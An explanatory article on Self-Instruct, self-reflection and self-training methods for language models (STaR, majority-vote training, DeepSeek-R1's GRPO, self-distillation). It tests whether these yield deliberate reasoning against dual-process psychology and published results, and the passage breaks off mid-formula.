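# Self-Instruct and self-reflection in large language models: do they produce deliberate reasoning?

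## What are Self-Instruct and self-reflection, and what counts as deliberate?

Self-Instruct trains a large language model on material that the model wrote itself. Starting from a few human examples, the model generates new instructions, any inputs they need, and answers to them. Yizhong Wang and colleagues introduced the method in December 2022. Self-reflection is a broader term for any step in which a model examines its own answer or reasoning in words, whether a prompt asks for this, training has instilled it, or it appears spontaneously. Both have grown into large families of methods, and researchers often credit them with turning models that answer at once into models that work their way to an answer.

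Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) write in *CogniDual Framework* that language models prompted to reason step by step show "deep reasoning capabilities paralleling human System 2", the psychologists' label for slow and effortful thought. This is a typical version of the claim that language models reason deliberately, and one of the sources they cite for it is the Self-Instruct paper. Judging the claim requires some knowledge of how these models learn and a definition of "deliberate" that a model could fail to meet.

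### How a model learns and answers

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Pretraining sets the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, by training it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Self-Instruct is a cheap way to get such a set. The base model is the model before whatever training is under discussion.

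Software produces text by picking a token according to the network's probabilities, adding it to the text and running the network again. Sampling means making that pick at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different tries. This complicates research on reflection, because any method that makes a model answer more than once gives it extra chances to reach the right answer, even if the method adds no insight.

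Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Each token becomes part of the input for later tokens, so intermediate results stay available. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own attempts at problems. A program checks each result by comparing it with a known answer or running code, and training then raises the probability of whatever the model wrote in the successful attempts.

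Majority vote, also called self-consistency, samples several independent answers from a model and takes the most common one. It needs no training. It helps when the samples that are wrong give different answers and the correct answer recurs. When most samples make the same mistake, the vote selects that wrong answer.

### Who checks the result

A method with "self" in its name may still rely on outside judgement. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), counts a method as self-improvement if it runs without continuous human supervision, even when a separate teacher model or verifier supplies the judgement. (A verifier is a model, or a role given to the same model, that judges whether an answer is correct.) This definition suits an engineer who wants to save human labour, but it is a poor one for asking where better reasoning comes from, because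 a known answer or a failed program test may give the model information it did not have. A model's opinion of its own answer adds no outside information, but it can still help if the model judges answers better than it produces them, a difference known as the generation–verification gap.

The main methods therefore sort in two ways, by what the model generates and by who checks it:

| The model generates | The model is its only judge | An outside check decides |
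|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Self-Instruct | Self-play on coding problems, where running the program settles the answer |
| Solutions | Training on the majority answer | Training on solutions that reach a known answer; reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| Critiques | Intrinsic self-correction: revising with no news of whether the answer was right | Revising code after reading its test results |
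| Grades | Training on scores the model gives its own answers | Training a verifier against known answers |

Self-Instruct uses simple filters to discard near-duplicates, but it belongs in the middle column because none of them tests whether an answer is right. A closed loop is training in which the model supplies every solution, judgement and reward. Yang and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any automated cycle.

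Published descriptions can make it unclear which column a method belongs in. Deng and colleagues write that their framework lets models train "independently of external interaction", but it relies on an outside check. A model answers each question twice, once directly and once with a chain of thought, and compares both answers with the dataset's standard answers. Where only the second answer is right, the model learns to give it directly. The smaller models also need preliminary training in how to make the comparison, using material written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

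### Fast and slow thinking

The word "deliberate" comes to this field from psychology. *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning* (Sloman, 1996) contrasts associative thought with deliberate, sequential analysis. When a person works out change at a cash register, for example, the answer sometimes just comes to mind, but at other times they have to break the amounts down and do the arithmetic as taught in school.

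The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the idea in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, using Keith Stanovich and Richard West's labels, System 1 and System 2. In *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from the book, Kahneman asks the reader to look at 17 × 24. Most people see at once that 123 cannot be the answer. Ruling out 568 takes longer, and reaching 408 means going through steps while holding intermediate results in memory. System 1 is fast and automatic, and it produces a steady stream of impressions, most of which System 2 accepts with little change. System 2 takes over when System 1 has no answer or when something violates expectations. Kahneman also warned that the two systems are "useful fictions", a shorthand that describes mental activity without explaining it.

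*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the two systems by what the model generates before its answer. In System 1, the model produces the final answer y directly from the input x. System 2 is any method in which the model generates intermediate tokens z before y. These tokens can be a chain of thought, a rephrased question, a critique, or the output of a long search over many separate calls to the model. The definition sets no standard for the quality of z, so even a model that recited the alphabet before answering would count as using System 2.

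In Yu and colleagues' own experiments, good answers depended only loosely on intermediate text. When asked to join the last letters of a list of words, Meta's open model Llama-2-70B-chat got 30.0% right by answering directly ("System 1") and 44.5% by rephrasing the question first ("System 2"). Yu and colleagues then sampled the slower method eight times per question, kept the majority answer, discarded the intermediate text and trained the model to give that answer directly. Accuracy rose to 98.0%. Training the model in the same way on its direct answers, without any rephrasing, raised accuracy to 69.5%, so much of the improvement came from training on consistent answers. On complex mathematics, however, they could not train the model to do without its chain of thought. The System 2 label therefore covers both tasks where intermediate text seems necessary and tasks where it seems dispensable.

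Other writers distinguish System 1 from System 2 differently. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a practitioner's guide to fast classifiers, calls modern language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they generate text one token at a time. By that definition, even a direct one-line answer would be System 2. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) applies the labels to the reasoning-effort setting, which developers can adjust from none to high in current models, because the two ends of that range resemble the two systems. Before such settings were common, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) argued that models could show both kinds of process, but noted that they lacked the short-term memory people use to re-examine their assumptions. Because usage varies so much, readers can infer very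 little from the label "System 2" about whether a method improves reasoning.

The psychology is in dispute too. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) answered five criticisms of theories they had helped to build. Lists of the two systems' features usually describe slow thinking as conscious, controlled, rule-based and abstract, and fast thinking as the opposite. The criticism most relevant to anyone borrowing the idea is that these features do not reliably occur together. Two of the critics, Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, pointed out that six such either/or features allow 64 combinations, while a strict two-system theory predicts only two.

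Evans and Stanovich accept the observation but reject the conclusion. They argue that a theory of two types of thinking needs only one feature that reliably separates them, and that the other features can be correlates that are not always present. They define the slow type by its heavy load on working memory and the ability to reason about hypothetical situations while keeping them separate from the real one. Speed and correctness are only correlates, and they call it a fallacy to assume that slow thinking is always correct.

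This is a good reply, but it is hard to apply to language models. The easiest thing to measure in a model is how much it writes, which corresponds to slowness, and slowness is only a correlate of deliberate reasoning. The defining features are much harder to carry over because there is no agreed equivalent of working memory in a language model, so researchers can only compare behaviour.

### Four tests of deliberate behaviour

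No standard test for deliberation in language models exists. The yardstick here is a working one, and reasoning counts as deliberate behaviour if it passes all four parts:

1. Revision fixes more answers than it breaks.
2. Effort follows difficulty or uncertainty.
3. The later text affects the answer.
4. The gain exceeds that of independent attempts at equal cost.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, then revises its answers, turning 10 of the 40 wrong answers into right ones and 9 of the 60 right answers into wrong ones. Its score rises only to 61, although it changed at least 19 answers. Reporting only the 10 corrections would make reflection look like a great success, while reporting only the final score would hide how much the model changed. The gain of one is no evidence of skill, because if each of those 19 changes were equally likely to help or to hurt, 10 or more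 would be corrections half the time. A split of 14 corrections to 5 new errors would be more persuasive, since chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 3 times in 100.

The effect of revision also depends on the starting score. In the example, revision repairs 25% of wrong answers and breaks 15% of right ones. Accuracy changes by (1 − a)f − ab, where a is the share of answers that were right at first, f is the share of wrong answers repaired and b is the share of right answers broken. At a = 0.6, this gives the gain of one point. At the same rates, a model that starts at 90 out of 100 falls to 79, because it has few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to break.

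A case study of ChatGPT in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) fits this arithmetic. Reflection raised scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and lowered them on HotpotQA, where an answer requires combining facts from several articles. It was more often harmful when the model's first answers were reliably right. But on questions that people judged harder, reflection helped even when a fair share of the first answers were already correct.

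Human studies also show why the first answer must be recorded. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviews experiments in which people answer a problem twice, first in a hurry, often while holding something else in memory, and then with as much time as they like. People who were right the second time had often been right the first time, so their final answers alone would have made reflection look far more useful than it was. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *A good architecture for fast and slow thinking*, reply that recent theories never relied heavily on the idea that only slow thinking can reach the correct answers to such problems, but they agree that older work exaggerated how often slow thinking overrides fast.

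The second test, on effort, has a counterpart in De Neys's model of when people start and stop deliberating. Suppose a person has two competing intuitions, with strengths I₁ and I₂ between 0 and 1. Uncertainty is U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|. Strengths of 0.9 and 0.2 give U = 0.3, and the person accepts the stronger intuition without further thought. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.7 give U = 0.9. If that is above the person's threshold, they deliberate until U falls back below it.

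Disagreement among a language model's sampled answers to a question is a rough measure of its uncertainty. A deliberate model should spend more effort on questions where these answers split evenly than on questions where they all match. Turning up a setting for every question does not count as deliberation by the model, because the developer makes the adjustment. A longer response does not necessarily show more deliberation either, because some problems have more steps. A four-digit multiplication takes more lines than a two-digit one, even when the model is equally sure of both.

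De Neys also notes that people sometimes deliberate only to find an argument for what they already believe, which is the reason for the third test. A model's answer can likewise be set early, before the model writes several paragraphs that lead up to it. Researchers can look for this by cutting the reasoning short, or by planting an error in it, and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer never changes, the text was not producing it.

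Many encouraging results are hard to interpret because the methods use extra computation. *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (2024) describes a form of self-reflection without outside feedback, in which the model generates K candidate answers independently, critiques each one, and then reads all the answers and critiques to produce an improved answer. This takes 2K + 1 model calls, or seven with three candidates. A fair comparison is therefore a majority vote over about seven fresh answers, adjusted for the length of the texts. Comparing the result with a single attempt would attribute any gains from extra sampling to reflection. *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports that reflection made ChatGPT less inclined to side with the majority of its candidates, and interprets this as a sign of more sophisticated decision-making, while acknowledging that accuracy sometimes fell. Under the fourth test, departing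 from the majority counts in reflection's favor only when it produces more right answers.

The model that went from 60 to 61 used three calls per question, for an answer, a critique and a revision. Suppose it had instead answered three times and taken a majority vote. If each question had two possible answers and each attempt had an independent 60% chance of being right, the vote would be right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, or on about 65 questions in 100. Revision would then have narrowly passed the first test and failed the fourth. In practice, the chance of being right varies between questions, and where it is below half, voting between two answers lowers accuracy. The score from independent attempts therefore can't be calculated from the average alone, and an experiment on reflection has to measure it.

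## What does a model learn from instructions it wrote itself?

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and the most likely continuation of an instruction may be another instruction or loosely related prose rather than an answer. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning a model on many instructions paired with suitable responses. In 2022, people had to write most of these pairs, which was expensive and tended to produce the same familiar kinds of task. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had OpenAI's GPT-3 write almost all of the pairs for about $600, then spent another $338 fine-tuning GPT-3 on them.

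### One task's path through Self-Instruct

Self-Instruct starts with 175 tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote, each with an instruction and one example of it carried out. GPT-3 then invented new tasks, including "Given a word, find out its length and its number of vowels."

To get a new instruction, a program draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by humans and two by GPT-3 in earlier rounds. The program numbers them under the line "Come up with a series of tasks" and ends the prompt at "Task 9:", so that the natural continuation is another task.

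GPT-3 then uses 31 labelled examples in the prompt to determine whether the new task is a classification task, meaning one with a small, fixed set of possible answers. The vowel task is not classification, because its answer could be almost any pair of numbers.

Next, GPT-3 writes an example of the task. For most tasks it works input-first, writing an input and then the answer. In one case it wrote the word "hello" and then "Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2". This order works badly for classification. For instance, when GPT-3 wrote examples for detecting grammatical errors, it usually produced sentences that had none. For classification tasks it therefore works output-first, listing the possible labels and then writing an input to fit each one.

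A new instruction joins the pool only if its wording differs enough from every instruction already there. The program measures this with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, the score is 2L/(m + n), and the program rejects any instruction that scores 0.7 or more against an existing one. The vowel task has 12 words. It would score 18/21, or 0.86, against the nine-word version "Given a word, find out its number of vowels", so the program would reject whichever came later. It would score only 4/18, or 0.22, against "Count the vowels in a word", so both would stay, although they ask for much the same thing. Other filters drop instructions that mention images or graphs, and examples that give different answers to the same input. The pipeline does not check whether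 an answer is correct, such as whether "hello" has two vowels.

Finally, the program joins the instruction and input into a prompt, varying the layout, and fine-tunes GPT-3 to produce the answer. For the vowel task, this makes GPT-3 more likely to write "Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2" after that prompt.

### Why half-wrong data helped

The full run produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable. GPT-3 had responded to the instruction "What is your salary?", for example, with a few lines of Python code. The instruction, input and answer were all valid in 54% of cases.

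Wang and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on 119 unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with written definitions. They used ROUGE-L to compare each response with a reference answer. This fine-tuning raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations and private user data, scored 40.8. Fine-tuning GPT-3 instead on the training data of T0, an earlier model that relied on extensive human labelling, gave 37.9.

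The starting score of 6.8 is misleadingly low. T5-LM, an untuned model with 11 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, scored 25.7 on the same test. Untuned GPT-3 usually wrote irrelevant or repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point, which lowers a ROUGE-L score sharply. If the reference answer is the single word "positive", a model that writes only that word scores 100, while a model that adds 99 more words scores 2 × 1/(1 + 100), or about 2 out of 100. A good part of the 33-point rise could therefore come from learning to answer and stop.

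The effect of adding data supports this reading. Gains on Super-NaturalInstructions levelled off after hundreds of generated instructions, while gains on 252 more practical tasks, which the researchers wrote and graded themselves, levelled off at about 16,000.

It also explains how such noisy data could help. A wrong answer to a request for a list may still be a list, and it still comes directly after the request and ends when it is complete. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested the effect of errors using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. They corrupted between 10% and 100% of the solutions and used them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the kind that Self-Instruct uses, on OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. Their main measure was how often at least one of two attempts was right. After fine-tuning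 alone, this fell from 43.6% with clean solutions to an average of 13.8% when every solution was corrupt. Adding reinforcement learning against the known answers raised it to about 60% at every level of corruption.

Misra and colleagues then cut the fine-tuning data to eight three-line examples containing false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning, the model reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% when it had started from thousands of correct solutions and 35.0% with no fine-tuning. The model learned from the false examples how to lay out a problem, its working and its answer, though it could hardly have learned arithmetic from them.

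This result comes from one small model on one set of problems, and the recovery depended on an outside check that Self-Instruct does not have. Without that check, errors in the solutions did lower accuracy. Noise is tolerable when a model is learning form, but Self-Instruct's own results also suggest that it hurts performance. When Wang and colleagues had a newer InstructGPT model rewrite all the answers, GPT-3 did 10% better on the practical tasks after training on them.

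The generated answers averaged 18.9 words, enough for a label, a short list or a sentence or two. The vowel example gives 5 and 2 without going through the letters, so imitating it doesn't train a model to count. Most of the data is like this, and fine-tuning on it trains a model to answer at once. The Self-Instruct paper is therefore an odd source for Deng and colleagues' claim that language models reason like human System 2.

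### Training on a stronger model's answers

Alpaca, which Stanford researchers released in March 2023, made the Self-Instruct recipe popular but changed the source of the data. A stronger OpenAI model produced 52,000 examples, and the researchers trained LLaMA, a smaller open model from Meta, on them. This is distillation, so the data can contain facts and methods that the smaller model lacks. When GPT-3 trains on its own output, by contrast, the data contains only what it could already write.

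*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) treats both Self-Instruct and Alpaca as imitation of a stronger model. That description fits Alpaca, but in Self-Instruct it fits only a side experiment in which a stronger model rewrote the answers. The paper's results are still useful, because if a model learns mostly style from a stronger model's answers, it should learn even less from its own.

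"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" tested models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters trained on conversations that people had held with ChatGPT and posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before this training, and sometimes did worse. Starting from a larger base model improved the results, but adding more conversations did not. In one example, the imitation model structured its explanation of a machine-learning algorithm as ChatGPT did, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the explanation was completely wrong.

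Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs resembling those in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Training on these pairs greatly improved LLaMA's accuracy on the test, bringing it close to ChatGPT's. Fine-tuning can therefore change more than style when the data focuses on the ability being tested.

### Does such tuning teach only style?

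In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later tuning teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for tuning. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, none of them written by the model. Human judges tended to prefer its answers to those of an equally large model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and in 43% of cases found them at least as good as GPT-4's.

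Preferences are weak evidence about reasoning, though. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new GSM8K problems and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it chose the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24% of the time.

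Raghavendra and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify the mistakes made by models trained on different amounts of data. Formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full set of about 7,500. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can improve more than style. However, the training data consisted of correct worked solutions from outside the model, so training on a model's own unchecked answers might not have the same effect.

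Defenders of the hypothesis reply that a model may need many examples to reach its best score and still need very little to reach a good one. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make this precise. Let θ be a model's weights, T a task and δ a target score. Then

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ.

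The program has to contain whatever adapts the model, such as a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would need a very long program without the model need only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough for Olmo3-32B to reach 72.2% on GSM8K, while none of the three models studied got above 29.6% untuned. With a program the size of an image file, Olmo3-32B reached 78.4%, and much larger programs added little.

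A few hundred bytes cannot hold enough information to teach arithmetic, so most of that ability must have been in the model already. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the definition protects the hypothesis from some objections by leaving "short" and "good" open. They also found a gain from post-training that they could not reproduce in the pretrained model with a program of any length they tried. Their best GSM8K score with SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 58.4% before its developers' post-training and 82.8% after it. That post-training included GSM8K's own training problems, so some of the gain may be specific to the test. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also concludes that reasoning might be less superficial than earlier findings suggested.

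The evidence suggests that Self-Instruct mainly teaches format. Its gains came early, despite a high rate of wrong answers, and included learning when to stop. But format can affect reasoning, since a model that learns to write a chain of thought may become more accurate without learning any new mathematics. Zhou and colleagues suspected a similar effect in their own data, where many responses acknowledge the question before answering it. Self-Instruct's one-line answers could not teach this habit, and several later methods were designed to produce better training material.

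### Better answers and better questions

In instruction backtranslation, a model writes instructions for answers that people have already written. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, began with 502,000 passages of human-written web text and trained LLaMA to write an instruction that each passage would answer. The model then graded the pairs on a five-point scale, and they trained it on the best 42,000 or so together with 3,200 human examples. Performance kept improving as they added pairs selected this way, but not when they added unselected pairs. This is further evidence against the idea that a few thousand examples are enough. The 65-billion-parameter version's score rose from 56.0% to 73.0% on a set of hard school science questions, but fell from 82.8% to 78.9% on questions about everyday physical situations.

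In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) have the model reason while it writes the data. For mathematics and science, the prompt contains two questions from a set of 893 hard ones. The model writes a new question of similar difficulty, works through it step by step and gives a final answer, such as a number, that a program can compare with others. It writes all the questions before training starts, whereas a model in self-play invents problems as it learns.

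Training then uses reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each question. It leaves out the reasoning used to write each question, so the model being trained does not imitate that text. The procedure resembles reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but a model generates the target answers, so they may be wrong.

Filtering therefore matters a great deal, and Yu and colleagues compare three filters:

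- Self-Consistency takes a majority vote on each question and keeps the question only if the winning answer gets at least half the votes. That answer becomes the target.
- RIP (Rejecting Instruction Preferences) uses a separate reward model, trained to score the quality of responses. It scores several responses to each question and judges the question by the lowest score, on the theory that a poor question produces some poor responses.
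- Answer-Consistency, their own proposal, keeps a question only if the majority answer matches the one that the model gave while writing it.

Answer-Consistency relies on the writer of a question having information that a solver lacks. A model that builds an equation around x = 7 has the solution before solving it. If most fresh attempts to solve the equation also give 7, the question is probably sound. But both answers come from the same model, so a mistake it makes consistently will pass the check.

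Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and averaged its accuracy over three mathematics tests and one science test. It scored 36.1% before training and 42.7% after training on plain Self-Instruct data, in which neither the questions nor the answers involved any reasoning. The table shows what happened when a model reasoned its way to the answers, and when it also reasoned while writing the questions:

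| Filter | Plain questions, reasoned answers | CoT-Self-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 53.0% |
| Self-Consistency | 53.6% | 55.1% |
| RIP | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| Answer-Consistency | not applicable | 57.2% |

Reasoned answers produce the largest gain, from 42.7% to 49.5%. Reasoning about the questions adds 3.5 points without a filter but only about 1.5 when both sets are filtered the same way, so part of its benefit seems to come from producing fewer bad questions. Training on the 893 original human-written questions gave 44.6%, compared with 54.2% for the same number of filtered synthetic ones.

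However, the model that wrote this data was Qwen3-4B, a version of the same model that Alibaba had already trained to reason, so the "self" in the method's name is only loosely accurate. When Qwen3-4B wrote the questions but Qwen3-4B-Base supplied the answers, accuracy without a filter was 42.5%, compared with 53.4% when Qwen3-4B also supplied the answers. When Qwen3-4B-Base wrote everything, with a majority vote to settle each answer, plain Self-Instruct reached 42.5% and the chain-of-thought version 42.3%. Both beat the untrained model by about six points, so a model can learn something from its own questions and answers. But planning the questions did not improve accuracy in that comparison, and most of the headline improvement depended on answers from a better-trained model.

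The method also applies to open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer. The model lists what two sample requests have in common, makes a plan and writes a new request. After training on these requests, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct won 53.9% of comparisons, against 47.4% with plain Self-Instruct and 46.8% with requests from real users. A reward model chose the training responses and GPT-4 models judged the comparisons, so these figures measure how often the GPT-4 models rated the answers better.

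### Writing the thoughts into the data

A more direct approach puts the thinking itself into the training text. In *ThinkPatterns-21k*, Wen, Ji and colleagues (2025) took 21,000 instructions with existing responses and inserted a passage of thought between each instruction and its response. They made five versions of the data, with the same instructions and responses but a different kind of thought in each. In the monologue version the thought is free-form, and in the decomposition version it breaks the problem into parts. In self-ask it is a series of questions and answers, in self-debate it is a set of arguments for and against a position, and in self-critic it is a draft response followed by comments on the draft.

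They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on each version. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, a judge model compared the responses with those of an older GPT-4. The models won the following percentages of comparisons:

| Thinking pattern | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 44.3 | 53.6 | 68.0 |
| Monologue | 32.5 | 31.2 | 66.2 | 71.6 |
| Decomposition | 21.9 | 46.7 | 58.4 | 50.8 |
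| Self-ask | 26.4 | 46.6 | 62.8 | 68.1 |
| Self-debate | 25.2 | 42.4 | 50.7 | 70.6 |
| Self-critic | 30.3 | 39.2 | 62.0 | 71.4 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit from most structured patterns, that the largest does better with free-form thought, and that every pattern improves substantially on having none. The last claim is wrong for 6 of the 20 combinations of pattern and model size in the table. Decomposition lowered the 32B model's score by 17 points, and monologue lowered the 7B model's by 13. But on AlpacaEval 2, a second set of requests, scored with a correction for response length, only decomposition at 32B fell below the model without thoughts. The effect of model size is also uneven, since on Arena-Hard three of the five patterns made the 7B model worse and four made the 14B model better.

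GPT-4o, not the Qwen models, wrote the thoughts, with the finished response in front of it and instructions to steer "toward the given answer". For the monologues, GPT-4o also had to include hesitation and self-correction, and the prompt supplied phrases such as "Hmm... let me think about this" and "Ah! Now I understand". The training text therefore reads like someone working towards a conclusion, although the conclusion came first. A model trained on it may still learn to use the thought to improve its response, but win rates can't establish that because they only measure which response a judge preferred, which can differ greatly from which response was right. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the less accurate model.

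## Can a model learn to reason from its own solutions?

A model can write its own reasoning and train on the attempts that succeed, instead of imitating GPT-4o's thoughts. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) showed this with a method called the Self-Taught Reasoner, which started from about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers, and produced thousands of worked solutions.

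### Keeping the reasoning that reaches the right answer

Each round of STaR has four steps:

1. The model attempts every problem, writing its reasoning and then an answer. The worked examples in the prompt show it the format.
2. A program keeps the attempts whose answers match the known ones.
3. The model retries each failed problem with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. If the new reasoning reaches that answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint, as though the model had solved the problem unaided.
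4. Fine-tuning trains the original model on everything the program kept, and the resulting model makes the attempts in the next round.

The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising. Without step 3, the model would train only on problems it could already solve. In step 3, for example, the model sees a question asking where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct, so it only has to find reasons for that answer.

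Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and tested it on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and on GSM8K:

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning to answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

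The GSM8K scores are low by current standards, but the comparison with direct answers was important in 2022. On CommonsenseQA, STaR almost matched the 73.0% scored by a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger that was trained to answer directly. When adding numbers of up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers alone. Hints made the biggest difference in addition, raising accuracy on two-digit sums from below 1% to 32% in a single round.

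Zelikman and colleagues describe this as a model improving itself by learning from its own reasoning. The model writes all the reasoning, but known answers from outside the model determine which reasoning it trains on, and in step 3 the model also sees the answer it should reach.

STaR checks only the final answer. A model that guessed on 100 CommonsenseQA questions would get about 20 right, and STaR would then train it on 20 worthless arguments. With yes-or-no questions, it would be about 50. Zelikman and colleagues found bad reasoning behind correct answers. In a typical case, the model stated that the answer must have the property in the question and asserted that the chosen option had it, without saying why. They also sampled more randomly to collect more correct attempts, but this let in more lucky answers and made the trained models worse. In the addition task, the written working eventually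 became meaningless.

Some of the reasoning seemed to improve. On questions that GPT-J answered correctly both before and after training, crowd workers were 30% more likely to rank the later reasoning higher. But they were also 74% more likely to prefer the later reasoning to explanations written by people, which Zelikman and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of getting good explanations from crowd workers.

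### Majority answers in place of known ones

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Jiaxin Huang and colleagues trained a model on its own solutions without an answer key. The model samples several solutions to each question, and a majority vote picks the answer. A program keeps every solution that reaches that answer, and the model is fine-tuned on these solutions in a mixture of formats. The answer is never checked against an outside source. If six of ten solutions arrive at 18 and the other four at the correct answer, 24, the model trains on the six wrong solutions and the four correct ones are discarded.

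The method can still work because a majority answer is often more accurate than a single attempt. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (2025) describes such training as a way to transfer the gains from extra sampling into the model itself. A fair test therefore compares the trained model's single answer with the original model's majority vote. Matching that vote in one attempt would save computation, but it would not mean the model could solve anything new.

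*Better, Faster* (2026) compared one self-training method on several Qwen2.5 models using known answers and using answers chosen by majority vote. Majority voting gave slightly worse results but still an average gain of 6.14%, so most of the benefit on those problems did not depend on known answers. Reinforcement learning can use the same votes as rewards, though that raises other problems.

### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

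STaR is close to reinforcement learning already. Its implicit objective is the expected number of correct answers,

J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)],

where ŷᵢ is the model's answer to problem i, yᵢ is the known answer, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Failed attempts contribute nothing to the update, which is the mathematical equivalent of discarding them.

The Chinese company DeepSeek extended this loop in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A first model, R1-Zero, skipped worked examples altogether. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), its rewards came from fixed rules that matched answers, ran code and checked the format. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at each problem and gives attempt i the score

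Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where r is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts are correct, each of those scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely, so the model also learns from its failures.

R1-Zero reasoned well and produced the much-discussed "aha moment", an apparent change of mind partway through a solution. But its text was hard to read and mixed languages, so for the full R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and then ran reinforcement learning. Next, it sampled solutions from the resulting model, kept the best and fine-tuned on them along with other material, about 800,000 examples in all. This stage applied STaR's filter at a much larger scale. A second round of reinforcement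 learning covered helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

GRPO has two weaknesses that later work tried to fix. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so a mistaken step in a correct solution becomes more likely along with the rest. When all the attempts at a problem fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### One model as teacher and student

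On-policy self-distillation addresses both weaknesses by running one model with two different prompts. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model as it currently stands. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, define two distributions over the next token. If x is the problem, y* a reference solution and ŷ₍<ₙ₎ the part of the attempt before token n, they are

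student: p_S(· | x, ŷ₍<ₙ₎) = p_θ(· | x, ŷ₍<ₙ₎)

teacher: p_T(· | x, y*, ŷ₍<ₙ₎) = p_θ(· | x, y*, ŷ₍<ₙ₎)

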